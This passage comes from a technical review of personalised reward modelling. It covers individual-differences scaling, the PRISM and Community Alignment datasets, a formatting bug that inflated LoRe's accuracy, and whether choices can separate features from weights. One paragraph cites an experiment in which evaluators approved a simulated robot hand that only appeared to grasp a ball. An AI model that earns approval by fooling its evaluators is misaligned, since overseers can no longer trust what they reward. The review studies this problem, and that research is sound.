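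However, he may not have seen different features. Feger asked how close the parties were to each person's own attitudes, so people with different ideal points on the same left–right line could produce different maps, as with the Dutch members of parliament. If his favourite party was not at an end of the line, parties on both sides of it would be distant from his attitudes, which would fold the line at that party.

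### How well random maps fit

Moving each party and category separately, as in step 5, raised the average fit from 0.773 to 0.926, but it took 12 extra numbers per person to adjust a map of 12 points. Lingoes and Borg acknowledged that they had no statistical theory for deciding how much improvement is enough.

Langeheine (1982), in *Statistical Evaluation of Measures of Fit in the Lingoes-Borg Procrustean Individual Differences*, ran PINDIS on random maps as a baseline. With ten points in two dimensions and a fixed map to match, 95% of random maps had a fit below about 0.35 without weights and 0.40 with them. When the program could move every point separately, this limit rose to about 0.90, so even a fit of 0.9 can occur by chance.

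Langeheine then retested the five colour-deficient tables, and the gain from weights exceeded the chance level in four. In the fifth, the fit rose from 0.891 to 0.920, which was not enough. A slightly smaller rise in another table, from 0.943 to 0.968, exceeded the chance level because gains count for more on Langeheine's scale when the fit is already close to perfect.

This baseline can rule out improvements that random maps would also produce. It does not show whether weights estimated from some of a person's judgments would predict the rest. Research on reward models uses that stricter test, in which weights that only fit noise tend to lower the score. Lingoes and Borg had found that personal weights generally did little better than no weights across many kinds of data, which was a reason to expect that they might not help much.

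### PRISM and Community Alignment

For chatbot responses, most of the evidence comes from two public datasets that record who made each choice.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They asked each participant to have six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two about something that reflected their values and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the program recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two responses at each turn. Participants received no guidelines about what makes a response good.

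*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) describes the larger Community Alignment dataset. Annotators chose the best of four responses to each prompt, and they wrote some of the prompts themselves while the researchers supplied the rest. To make the opening responses differ, the researchers asked one language model to write three at once that represented diverse values, and added its ordinary response as the fourth.

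| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Where they come from | 75 countries of birth | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |

Kirk and colleagues found that preferences in PRISM differed even among participants who had sent almost the same message, such as seven religious and seven irreligious people who asked whether God exists. In the American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice among the four on offer. But people with identical tastes would also disagree if they rated inconsistently, so these results do not show that personal weights would predict what people choose.

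### Separating what people share from how they deviate

*Reward Basis Decomposition* is a method for measuring how much personal weights contribute. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, start with a shared reward basis, as in LoRe, but split each person's weights into two parts:

wᵢₖ = w̄ₖ + δᵢₖ

Here w̄ₖ is the population's weight on basis function k, and δᵢₖ is person i's deviation from it. Suppose Ann and Ben were the whole population. Ann's weights on honesty and harm are 2 and −1, and Ben's are 1 and −2, so the population's weights would be about 1.5 and −1.5. Ann's deviation is then 0.5 on each feature, and Ben's is −0.5 on each. The frank response X has 1 unit of honesty and 1 of harm, so the population's weights give it a score of 0. Using only those weights, the model gives each person a 50% chance of choosing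 X over the evasive response Y. Adding the deviations changes this to 73% for Ann and 27% for Ben.

If the deviations carry real information about people, setting them all to zero after fitting should make the model worse at predicting new choices. This is much like going back from step 3 to step 2 of PINDIS.

Eldagla and colleagues fitted the basis, the population's weights and the deviations together, using the Bradley–Terry loss. They penalized the population's weights and the deviations separately to discourage large deviations without shrinking the shared weights. The weights can be positive or negative. The inputs were 4,096 numbers per response from a frozen reward model.

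The main test used 200 people from Community Alignment who had written in English and supplied at least 50 pairs each, with a median of 225. The researchers held out whole conversation turns instead of single pairs. One choice among four responses can yield three pairs that all contain the winner. If some of those pairs were used for training and others for testing, a model could score well by recognising the winner.

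The original reward model predicted 64.0% of held-out choices, and the new model did about 3 percentage points better. Removing the personal deviations changed the new model's accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, or about six of the 9,010 test pairs, so the whole improvement came from the shared weights. If the new model had been compared only with the original, the gain would have looked like an effect of personalisation.

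The ± covers repeated fits with different random seeds and numbers of basis functions, but not the choice of people, so a different 200 users could give a somewhat different result. Within this sample, neither removing the penalty on the deviations nor keeping only the 37 people with at least 250 pairs produced a gain. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, a person's own fitted weights predicted their choices no better than the weights of another person picked at random.

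Newcomers did not benefit either. Eldagla and colleagues trained the model on 140 people, froze the parts of it that everyone shares, and estimated only the deviations of the other 60. The table shows accuracy on the newcomers' held-out choices.

| Pairs from each newcomer | Population's weights | Adapted weights | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
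| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The population's weights beat the original reward model by 2.9 points for these newcomers, about the same margin as for people in the training data. Adapting the weights to each person never helped.

### Planted preferences

A method that could not detect personal weights would also have found nothing, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs on 60 artificial users. They created these users to like and dislike different qualities, so any two often wanted opposite responses. In one test, a single set of weights predicted 52% of these users' choices, and personal weights predicted 91%.

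They also planted preferences in PRISM. They removed any existing preference along one direction in the 4,096 numbers, then made half the users favour that direction and the other half oppose it. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy was 0.54 with nothing planted and 0.83 with the planted preferences. PRISM therefore has enough data per person to reveal a strong split between two opposing groups.

Real preferences could be much harder to find than the planted ones. Even the weakest planted signal was half as large as the typical difference between two responses. If that difference were spread evenly over 4,096 directions, only 1/64 of its length would lie along each one, so the planted signal would be 32 times as large as the difference along any single direction. Real differences are less evenly spread, but the test still provides little evidence about whether the method can find preferences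 that are faint or involve many directions. Even among the artificial users, the method matched only about half to their own planted preferences.

### The error behind LoRe's accuracy

LoRe's published results had looked much better. On PRISM, Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% accuracy for LoRe and 62.5% for a single reward model, with only about four training examples per person. LoRe did equally well on people in the training data and on newcomers.

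Eldagla and colleagues ran the released code and found that it stored the chosen response as plain text but the rejected one as a list, so the rejected text reached the reward model with brackets and quotation marks around it. A model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation without learning anything about preferences. The test data had the same fault, so testing on held-out choices did not expose it.

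With the faulty formatting, accuracy was about 98%. Once both responses had the same format, it fell to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. The LoRe researchers confirmed in private correspondence that the preprocessing error had affected their published figures. The published accuracy of 71.0% matches neither number, so it is unclear how much of it is due to the error. The corrected figure agrees with Lee and colleagues' independent test, in which LoRe did no better than a single model on PRISM.

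LoRe also overfitted in the new comparison on Community Alignment. It predicted 99.5% of the training choices but only 61% of the held-out ones, while the new model predicted 72.5% and 67%. LoRe nearly matched the original reward model when it had one basis function and fell behind when it had more.

### Positive results on real users

The best remaining result for LoRe comes from the Reddit summaries, where 40 paid workers each labelled about 4,000 pairs. Bose and colleagues learned the basis from 20 workers and estimated weights for the other 20 from 50 choices each. They repeated this with 20 random splits and report these averages over all 40 workers:

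| Comparisons from each training worker | One reward model | LoRe | LoRe's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60.0% | 65.6% | 5.6 |
| 150 | 63.7% | 66.5% | 2.8 |

These are real choices, and the lead is larger than the variation between splits (about 1 point). But the lead halves when each training worker supplies 50 more comparisons, mostly because the single model improves. In the first row, that model had to learn 4,096 coefficients from 2,000 comparisons, so some of its deficit may be due to too little data or regularisation. In Lee and colleagues' comparison on the same kind of data, LoRe's lead was only 0.8 points. Eldagla and colleagues did not repeat the test on the summaries.

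*One Adapts to Any* (2026), which presents another personalised method, also tests on 40 of these workers. If several methods succeed on the same 40 people, their results are not independent evidence about people in general.

On PRISM, the choice of baseline matters more than any credible gain from personal weights. VRF scored 61.8%, about 2 points above the single model in the same study, but in other studies, models that ignore who is choosing have scored higher. A fine-tuned reward model in *P-GenRM* (2026) reached 63.3%, as did the population's weights in Eldagla and colleagues' study. A single model in *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) reached 64.0% on people not in its training data. A 2-point lead over one baseline is therefore weak evidence for personal weights, though these figures do not show that VRF is worse, because the studies used different splits and language models.

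PReF's study of volunteers, which had no version tuned to the average volunteer, lacks the control that removing the deviations provides.

Raj found a clearer personal difference, though in ratings instead of choices. He started from one reward model's score r for a response and fitted two numbers for each of 1,394 PRISM participants:

ratingᵢ = αᵢ · r + βᵢ

The slope αᵢ is the number of points by which person i's slider rating changes per unit of reward, and the offset βᵢ is the rating that person gives when the reward is zero. Because each participant gave few ratings, Raj pulled both estimates towards the population average. The person's own estimate gets a share of τ² / (τ² + V), where τ² is the true variance between people and V is the variance due to noise. If τ² = 1 and V = 3, the result is one quarter the person's own estimate and three quarters the average.

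These personal slopes and offsets reduced the typical error in predicting new ratings from 25.5 to 23.3 points, or by 8.6%, but the model still picked the right winner in 68.34% of pairs. That share cannot change when the slopes are positive, because each participant's predicted ratings keep the same order as the rewards. Suppose two responses have rewards of 2 and 1. A strict participant with a slope of 5 and an offset of 40 gives them 50 and 45, and a generous one with a slope of 10 and an offset of 60 gives them 80 and 70, so both prefer the first response.

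The slopes can still improve the probabilities that a model assigns to choices, because a steeper slope makes the model more confident that a person will choose the higher-scoring response. But the slopes represent how people use a rating scale, and changing them would not change which response the model recommends to anyone. Researchers who report only rating error could easily mistake differences in slope for differences in priorities.

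### Few pairs per person

The most obvious explanation for the lack of gain on PRISM is a shortage of data, since the median participant made 19 comparisons. This explanation is less convincing for Community Alignment, where even people with more than 250 pairs showed no benefit. But those pairs overlap. If each choice among four responses supplied three pairs, 225 pairs represent only 75 choices, and the researchers used about 45 of these for training.

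After 45 choices, even if all of them involved frankness, an estimate of how often someone prefers the franker answer would typically be off by about 7 percentage points. Smaller differences from the crowd would mostly go unnoticed, and they would matter little for accuracy, because a slightly stronger or weaker preference rarely changes which response a model predicts the person will choose. Lack of data could therefore hide many small personal differences, or large ones that affect few prompts, but probably not large ones that affect most prompts.

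### Features missing from the embeddings

Personal weights can only use features that the frozen reward model has recorded. Eldagla and colleagues used only one such model, which its developers had trained to predict a single common preference. That training could have blurred distinctions that people disagree about.

To find the direction for a concept, the researchers had a language model write pairs of responses that differed in that concept, then averaged the differences between the reward model's numbers for the two responses. The directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98, where 1 means identical, so a model restricted to these two directions could hardly distinguish someone who cares about safety from someone who cares about values. This similarity may be partly due to the responses, because the directions changed when a different language model wrote the responses.

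The researchers inserted the planted preferences directly into the reward model's numbers, so the test showed that the method can find a preference those numbers contain, but not that they contain real people's preferences. Personal features, such as the extra harm that Cem sees only in medical answers, would cause the same problem.

### Responses that hardly differ

In a weighted sum, person i's weight on feature k affects a choice only through the product

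wᵢₖ · (fₖ(A) − fₖ(B))

If the two responses have the same amount of a feature, a person's weight on that feature is multiplied by a difference of zero, so it doesn't affect the choice and can't be inferred from it. People can then have very different priorities and still make the same choices.

In a survey separate from the Community Alignment annotation, Zhang and colleagues questioned 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Participants chose between responses that the researchers had written to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Their choices varied widely within each country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their responses leaned towards secular values and self-expression. In 60–80% of cases, none of the four responses a model wrote expressed traditional values,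 or none put economic and physical security first.

They then tested whether such preferences could be learned from PRISM's responses at all. A language model relabelled the pairs as if the annotator always wanted, say, the more traditional response, and the researchers fine-tuned chatbots on those labels. Although this preference was completely consistent, fine-tuning on PRISM's original responses barely moved the chatbots towards it. With responses written to be diverse, the fine-tuned chatbots beat their original versions about 70–90% of the time.

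This is a good explanation for PRISM but a weaker one for Community Alignment, whose opening responses were meant to solve the problem. But Eldagla and colleagues kept only the English part of that dataset, leaving out two thirds of the comparisons and probably much of the disagreement between countries.

People may also agree about many responses. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can pick the response that suits a particular user. Models given no information about the user still did better than chance, which the researchers attribute to an overlap between personal and universal preferences. Almost everyone prefers a clear, correct answer to a confused one, so a model can predict that choice without personal weights.

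The limited range of responses and the single set of embeddings seem the most likely explanations, because the planted preferences make a shortage of data a less likely explanation. Researchers could test both by repeating the analysis on the French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi comparisons with several language models. Once the embeddings are ready, one fit for 200 people takes about three minutes on an ordinary processor.

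## Can choices reveal whether features or weights differ?

Even if personal weights had predicted choices on PRISM and Community Alignment, that would not have shown that people have different priorities. Many differences in what people notice have exactly the same effect on their choices as differences in what they care about.

### Distorted features

Suppose Mia has Ann's weights, 2 on honesty and −1 on harm, but bluntness itself strikes her as hurtful, so half of any honesty also counts as harm in her eyes. For a response with honesty h and harm m, her score is

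2h − (m + 0.5h) = 1.5h − m

Someone who sees the same harm as Ann but gives honesty a weight of only 1.5 would score every response as Mia does, so no number of comparisons could distinguish that person from Mia.

The same thing happens with any linear distortion. If φ is the list of shared features and the matrix A turns it into one person's own features, then

w · (Aφ) = (Aᵀw) · φ

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the shared features, with Aᵀw as the weights. Stretching, shrinking or mixing the features therefore always looks like a change of weights.

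A difference in weights can also be described as a difference in features. Ben's weights are 1 for honesty and −2 for harm, but he would make the same choices if he had Ann's weights of 2 and −1 and saw half as much honesty and twice as much harm (2 × ½ = 1 and −1 × 2 = −2). So a model that pools only the features and a model that pools only the weights can fit Ann and Ben equally well, and held-out accuracy cannot show which is right.

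Choices can still show that a list of shared features is too short, because no single matrix can reproduce the extra harm that Cem sees only in frank medical answers. A developer could add "harm in medical answers" to the list, with a weight of −2 for Cem and zero for everyone else. The predictions would be right, but they would be equally right if Cem saw the same harm as others and minded it more in medicine.

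This ambiguity is harmless if a developer only wants to predict choices and people's beliefs stay the same, but it matters when beliefs are wrong. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which evaluators watched a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew what the evaluators believed could attribute their approval to grasping and reward the robot for actually grasping the ball.

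Lang and Forré's theory separates the features a person believes are present from those that are, and assumes that the developer knows the person's beliefs. Even then, the weights may remain uncertain. Suppose Cem believes that every frank answer he is shown has honesty 1 and harm 3, and he scores them all −1. Weights of 2 and −1 fit his scores, but so do weights of −1 and 0. For an answer that is frank and harmless, the first set gives a score of 2 and the second gives −1, so showing him such an answer would reveal which set is right. In general, the combinations of features that a person believes they have seen must cover the combinations that can occur.

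### Recombining a reward basis

LoRe and PReF have a further problem because they learn the features, as well as the weights, from the choices. The table shows the weights of Ann, Ben and Gus on two different bases.

| Person | Honesty | Harm | Honesty + harm | Honesty − harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Ben | 1 | −2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gus | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Each person's score for a given response is the same on both bases. For example, response X has honesty 1 and harm 1, so Ann scores it 2 − 1 = 1 on the original basis and 0.5 × 2 + 1.5 × 0 = 1 on the new one. But Ann and Ben weight both features differently on the original basis and only one feature differently on the new basis, so their apparent disagreement depends on which basis the program happened to find.

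Shenfeld and colleagues state the general rule. Multiply the basis scores by any invertible matrix R, multiply the weights by its inverse, and the two changes cancel:

w · φ = ((R⁻¹)ᵀw) · (Rφ)

PReF's penalty on large weights does not prevent this. It adds up the squares of the weights, which gives 2² + 1² = 5 for Ann. Rotating the axes by any angle does not change this total.

Eldagla and colleagues conclude that individual basis functions have no meaning in their model. A suitable choice of R could make a basis function resemble a concept such as safety as closely or as little as one liked, without changing any prediction. They therefore interpret only quantities that do not depend on R, such as each person's complete score function. For readers who want named axes, they suggest taking the directions in which people's score functions vary most and rotating them by a standard rule. This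 makes the axes reproducible, but they are then set by the rule rather than by people's choices.

### Why similarity judgments fix the axes

INDSCAL's axes cannot be rotated in this way if people's weights differ enough, because similarity data have an extra index. Each judgment involves one person and two items.

Under a linear score, choices reduce to a table of persons by comparisons, even though each choice has the same three indices (a person and two responses). If A leads B by 2 points and B leads C by 1, A must lead C by 3, so one row of a person's response-by-response table determines all the others. Distances are not redundant in this way. If B is 3 units from A and C is 4 units from A, B and C can be anywhere from 1 to 7 units apart.

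The extra index helps because it limits how the shared positions can change without changing the fit. Let F hold the shared positions, and let Dᵢ be a diagonal matrix of person i's weights. INDSCAL's table of scalar products for that person is F Dᵢ Fᵀ. If an analyst replaces F with FR, Dᵢ must become R⁻¹Dᵢ(R⁻¹)ᵀ to keep the table the same. INDSCAL requires this new matrix to be diagonal for every person. When people's weights differ enough, R can therefore only reorder or rescale the dimensions. A reward basis has no such restriction, since any new list of weights is allowed.

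*Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, a 2016 overview, explains that factoring a two-way table never gives a unique answer above one dimension without added constraints, whereas factoring a three-way table usually does under mild conditions.

### What constraints on the weights restore

A basis with one function can still have its sign reversed, although it cannot be rotated. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies experts who share one score, each with a personal weight that is negative if they systematically pick the worse option. Reversing the signs of the score and all the weights leaves every probability the same, so we cannot tell from the choices alone which experts have negative weights.

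Requiring positive weights removes this ambiguity, but then a single feature cannot represent people who want opposite things. Eldagla and colleagues tested this on their artificial users. With one basis function, LoRe, whose weights cannot be negative, predicted 50.9% of held-out choices, while their own model with signed weights predicted 89.0%. With two functions, LoRe reached 88.8% because it could learn a direction and its opposite.

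LoRe's weights must also sum to 1, which narrows the possible bases further. Write Ann's score function as (2, −1) and Ben's as (1, −2). With two basis functions, everybody has to lie on the straight line between them. That rules out the basis of honesty + harm and honesty − harm, but many others remain:

| Basis functions (honesty, harm) | Ann's weights | Ben's weights |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) and (0, −3) | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.67 |
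| (4, 1) and (−1, −4) | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| (2, −1) and (1, −2) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The ends can move outwards along the line without limit. A developer can fix their positions by assuming *separability*, which *Dual Simplex Volume Maximization for Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2024) calls a strong assumption. Here it would mean that each basis function has at least one user who gives it all their weight. The users at the extremes, Ann and Ben in this example, would then define the basis. If the data contain no such users, a developer who assumes separability will mistake mixtures of values for the basic ones.

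Under a weaker condition, the weights only have to be "sufficiently scattered". Roughly, *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) requires people's weights to spread out enough that some of them reach each edge of the permitted region, so each basis function needs some users who give it zero weight. However, the uniqueness theorem in *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) requires both the weights and the basis scores to be non-negative and well scattered. The paper describes this as unlikely in practice and mentions recommender systems as one place where it fails. Reward scores can also be negative, so LoRe's constraints alone do not give its basis functions a fixed meaning.

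### Three explanations for an even split

Choices don't even reveal whether people who disagree have different views. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, model an annotator who may prefer A, prefer B, or have no answer because the two are tied, unclear or impossible to compare. In their model, an annotator without an answer flips a fair coin when the interface forces a choice.

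Suppose that half of a large set of anonymous choices favour A. At least three different populations would produce this result:

- Everybody has a preference each time, but it varies at random from one occasion to the next.
- Half the people always prefer A, and the other half always prefer B.
- Nobody has a preference, and everyone is guessing.

A developer should average out the disagreement in the first population and personalise in the second. In the third, it would be better to let people abstain or to ask a clearer question. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no analysis of anonymous forced choices can distinguish such populations, however many choices there are.

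They also work out how much remains open. Call a person's chance of choosing A minus their chance of choosing B their *lean*, so that someone who picks A 80% of the time has a lean of 0.6. Let μ be the average lean, τ the variance of people's leans, and α the share of responses with no real answer. Anonymous choices determine μ, but τ and α can take any values that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

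If 70% of choices favour A, μ is 0.4. The lasting disagreement τ can then be anything from 0 to 0.84, and up to 60% of the responses may be guesses.

Assuming that guesses are fair coin flips is optimistic. If guesses lean one way, for example towards the response on the left, even the estimate of μ will be wrong. Some evidence suggests that careless or uncertain answers do lean. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that inconsistent ratings in two datasets were biased in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

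### Asking the same person twice

Repeating a question to the same person reveals the lasting part. Code a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1, so that the product of two choices is 1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. For two people picked at random, the product averages μ². For two answers from one person it averages μ² + τ, because that person's lean is the same both times. The chances of a disagreement are therefore

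two people: (1 − μ²) / 2
one person, twice: (1 − μ² − τ) / 2

and the difference between them is τ/2. If two people disagree 40% of the time and one person disagrees with themselves 25% of the time, the difference is 0.15 and τ is 0.30.

With that much disagreement between people, τ could have been as high as 0.80, so well under half of the variation lasts. A τ of 0.30 can also arise without two opposing camps. Half the people might pick the more popular response 99.7% of the time, while the other half have hardly any preference and pick it 45% of the time. This would give the same 40% and 25%.

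The calculation assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their lean. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which would make τ too large. If people change their minds between sessions, the change counts as noise and makes τ too small.

Letting people choose neither response reveals α directly, but not τ. Only repeats and abstentions together determine all three quantities. Saravanan and colleagues checked this on simulated data and found that a program with both kinds of data could reliably decide whether to average, personalise or ask again. For a single question, their guarantee requires about 15,000 repeated pairs to place τ on the right side of a threshold 0.1 away with 95% confidence. A developer would do better to spread the repeats over many questions and estimate the average.

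### Repeated moral dilemmas

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Their second study analysed responses from 52 people, each of whom completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six dilemmas appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order each time.

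On three easy dilemmas, more than 99% of choices went the same way. On the three controversial ones, the more popular patient got 53%, 63% and 72% of the choices, and participants gave their own usual answer 86–88% of the time.

These figures allow a rough estimate of τ. Two participants would disagree about a controversial dilemma 40–50% of the time, depending on the dilemma, and the same participant would answer differently on two occasions about 20% of the time. τ is therefore roughly 0.45 to 0.6, a little over half of its maximum. This suggests that moral disagreement about these patients is largely real, but a developer who asked everyone only once would mistake a good deal of noise for real disagreement.

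Carelessness alone does not explain the noise. Participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice, and their answers were less stable when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. Some of the disagreement within a person comes from having only 60 answers per session, since even models fitted to a perfectly consistent rule agreed on 89%. The models of different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions and so had less error, which makes the 7-point gap too small. Even so, weights estimated from one session don't describe a person reliably.

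Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the design with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to a repeated dilemma 6–20% of the time, most often when the patients' features supported different choices. Many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and stopped looking at the rest. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a researcher cannot tell from choices alone why someone changed, even with hundreds of choices from the same person.

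There is less evidence about chatbot responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. If the other 32% were all reversals, τ could be at most 0.36, because two random people cannot disagree more than half the time on average. Some of the 32% may instead have been changes to or from "about the same", which the interface allowed, and the sample is tiny. But if people are typically this inconsistent, noise could hide much of the personal variation that reward models have not detected.

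### Several acceptable answers

Forced choices can also create disagreement between people who would accept either answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year of Malaysia's independence, which is 1957 if one means the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if one means the formation of Malaysia.

Twenty Malaysians judged responses to 107 prompts about local issues. Three people saw each prompt with three responses, marked each response as acceptable or not, and wrote a reason for each judgment. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three people. The response in third position won outright on only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73.

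The 79% is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses, and if they had chosen them at random, two or more responses would have won a majority on about 80% of prompts. The result shows that people often find several responses acceptable, but it is very weak evidence about whether they accept the same ones.

A person can also accept two responses without being indifferent between them, so the 79% does not estimate α. It does suggest that many forced choices are between two answers the person would accept, so a reward model that treats the answer not chosen as bad is learning something the annotator didn't mean.

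### Data that can separate features from weights

Repeated judgments can show that a disagreement lasts, but not why. Saravanan and colleagues point out that it may come from different readings of the task as well as from different values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives the example of annotators who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. All of these annotators would pass every consistency test, so a developer needs other kinds of data to find out whether they differ in features or in weights.

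| Data | What they can determine | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The same question again | How much disagreement lasts | Why it lasts |
| An option to choose neither | How often people have no preference | Whether they are indifferent or unsure |
| Judgments against two fixed standards | The average and the spread of scores | The cause of the spread |
| Similarity judgments | Which differences people notice | Which way they want each feature to go |
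| Stated reasons | Which features people mention | Features they use without mentioning |
| Evidence between two choices | The weight on the belief that changed | All the other weights |

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) explains why fixed standards are useful. Its model gives each response an average score and a spread. Doubling all the averages and spreads would leave every predicted choice the same, so comparisons between responses cannot determine either. But suppose 84% of judgments put a response above a standard set at 0, and 50% put it above a standard set at 1. If the response's scores follow a bell curve, their average and standard deviation must both be 1.

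Similarity judgments give more direct evidence about features than choices do. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) show a person three robot movements and ask which two are most alike. They train a neural network to place similar movements close together, and the robot then uses those positions as features when it learns preferences from ordinary comparisons.

In simulations with four true features, 1,000 similarity answers produced better features than 1,000 preference answers. The preference answers often produced worse features than a network with random settings, apparently because the network picked up accidental patterns. In the more complex simulation, 100 similarity answers were too few to help.

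Ten people then each answered 100 similarity questions about a robot arm moving near a table and a laptop. The map learned from all their answers predicted the true features twice as well as a random one. It also helped to predict preferences, including those of a person whose similarity answers the researchers had left out. This is evidence that people can share a feature space, though the researchers had told everyone which two features mattered. The study does not test whether the participants' own maps differed, because the researchers fitted one map to everybody.

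Separate maps could in principle distinguish Ben from someone who has Ann's weights but sees distorted features. Ben could judge how far an evasive, harmless answer is from one that adds a unit of honesty and from one that adds a unit of harm. If he sees features as Ann does, the two will seem equally far away. If he sees half the honesty and twice the harm, the harmful answer will seem four times as far away as the honest one.

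The test fails if people judge similarity by what they care about. Ben minds harm more, so he may rate the harmful answer as less similar even though he sees the same amount of harm. Some SIRL participants found it hard to trade off the two features when judging similarity, and Bobu and colleagues accept that preferences may affect the answers to such questions.

The reasons people give for their choices are another source of evidence. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examined explanations by eight annotators in two datasets and found stable personal differences in what they cited and how they argued. One annotator repeatedly considered whether two texts had the same domain or shared exact phrases. This suggests that reasons contain information about features that a label does not. But some of the differences are in vocabulary and level of detail, which may reflect how people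 write more than what they notice.

Evidence between two choices is the most direct test, because it changes what a person believes while, ideally, leaving their weights alone. For Cem, X's lead over Y was −1 when he put the harm at 3, and 1 after the study persuaded him that it was 1. His weight on harm is the change in the lead divided by the change in his belief:

(1 − (−1)) / (1 − 3) = −1

This is his true weight, and not the −3 that a model with shared features would give him.

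Two lines of research suggest that people's choices respond to their beliefs. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work by the same researchers in which correcting students' mistaken theories changed their preferences about education. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* reports a human study in which priming labelers shifted both their beliefs about an AI agent and their preferences.

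Neither result gives anyone's weights. To find those, a researcher would have to record each person's beliefs before and after they see the evidence, in units that mean the same both times. The evidence would also have to change the belief without changing what people care about, and a vivid account of an injury might change both. Some people would also need to answer twice without seeing any evidence. In the kidney studies, up to a fifth of the answers changed with no new information, so if a quarter of people switch after reading a study, most of them might have switched anyway.

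## Combining the estimates into one objective

Even if a developer knows everyone's features and weights exactly, a system that serves all of them still needs one score for each option. People's scores may have no common unit, so adding them up may not give a meaningful total.

### What people's weights can be compared for

If Eli doubled all his ratings of how different things are, his INDSCAL weights would quadruple, although he would find the same pairs alike. Scaling researchers call such data *conditional*, meaning that a person's numbers can be compared only with that person's other numbers. *Effects of conditionality on INDSCAL and ALSCAL weights* (MacCallum, 1977) examined the consequences for INDSCAL and for ALSCAL, the program by Takane and colleagues. *Statistical Tests of Group Differences in ALSCAL-Derived Subject Weights*, by Rodgers, cites the conclusion that a person's weights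 are best interpreted as an angle.

If we plot each person's two weights as a point and draw a line to it from the origin, Dana's weights of 1 and 1 give a line at 45 degrees, and Eli's weights of 1 and 0.0625 give one at about 4 degrees. If Eli doubles his ratings, his weights become 4 and 0.25, which makes his line four times as long but does not change its angle. The angle shows how Eli divides his attention between the dimensions, so we can say that he favours the first dimension more than Dana does, but not that he cares more about it in absolute terms. Rodgers points out that the length means different things in different scaling programs.

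One remedy is to divide each person's weights by their sum. In Rodgers' simulations, tests for differences between groups were more robust to noise when they used these rescaled weights than when they used angles. Rescaling is a good way to compare priorities but, by design, it removes any information about how strongly people feel.

The magnitude of a person's weight vector in a reward model reflects how consistently that person chooses. They may choose consistently because they care a great deal about the outcome or because they read carefully. A developer who assumes that everyone is equally careful can treat consistency as a measure of how strongly each person cares, which provides a common unit for combining their preferences. But if some people read more carefully than others, they get extra influence over the combined objective.

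Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) argue in *MixDPO* that standard preference training assumes one strength for all preferences, so common but weak preferences can outweigh rare but strong ones. Their method treats strength as a random quantity and learns its distribution while training the chatbot. On PRISM, this widened the margin by which the chatbot favoured the preferred responses, averaged with equal weight on each demographic group. However, the method learns how much strength varies across a dataset but not whose preferences are strong, and it still infers strength from choices. Response times might help, since Halpern and colleagues note that they can carry information about preference strength, but they also depend on how fast each person reads.

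### One example with three possible winners

Nora cares only about the first of two features, and Omar cares only about the second. They have to share one of three options.

| Option | Features | Nora | Omar | Average | Nora, rescaled | Omar, rescaled | Sum of rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | (0, 4) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
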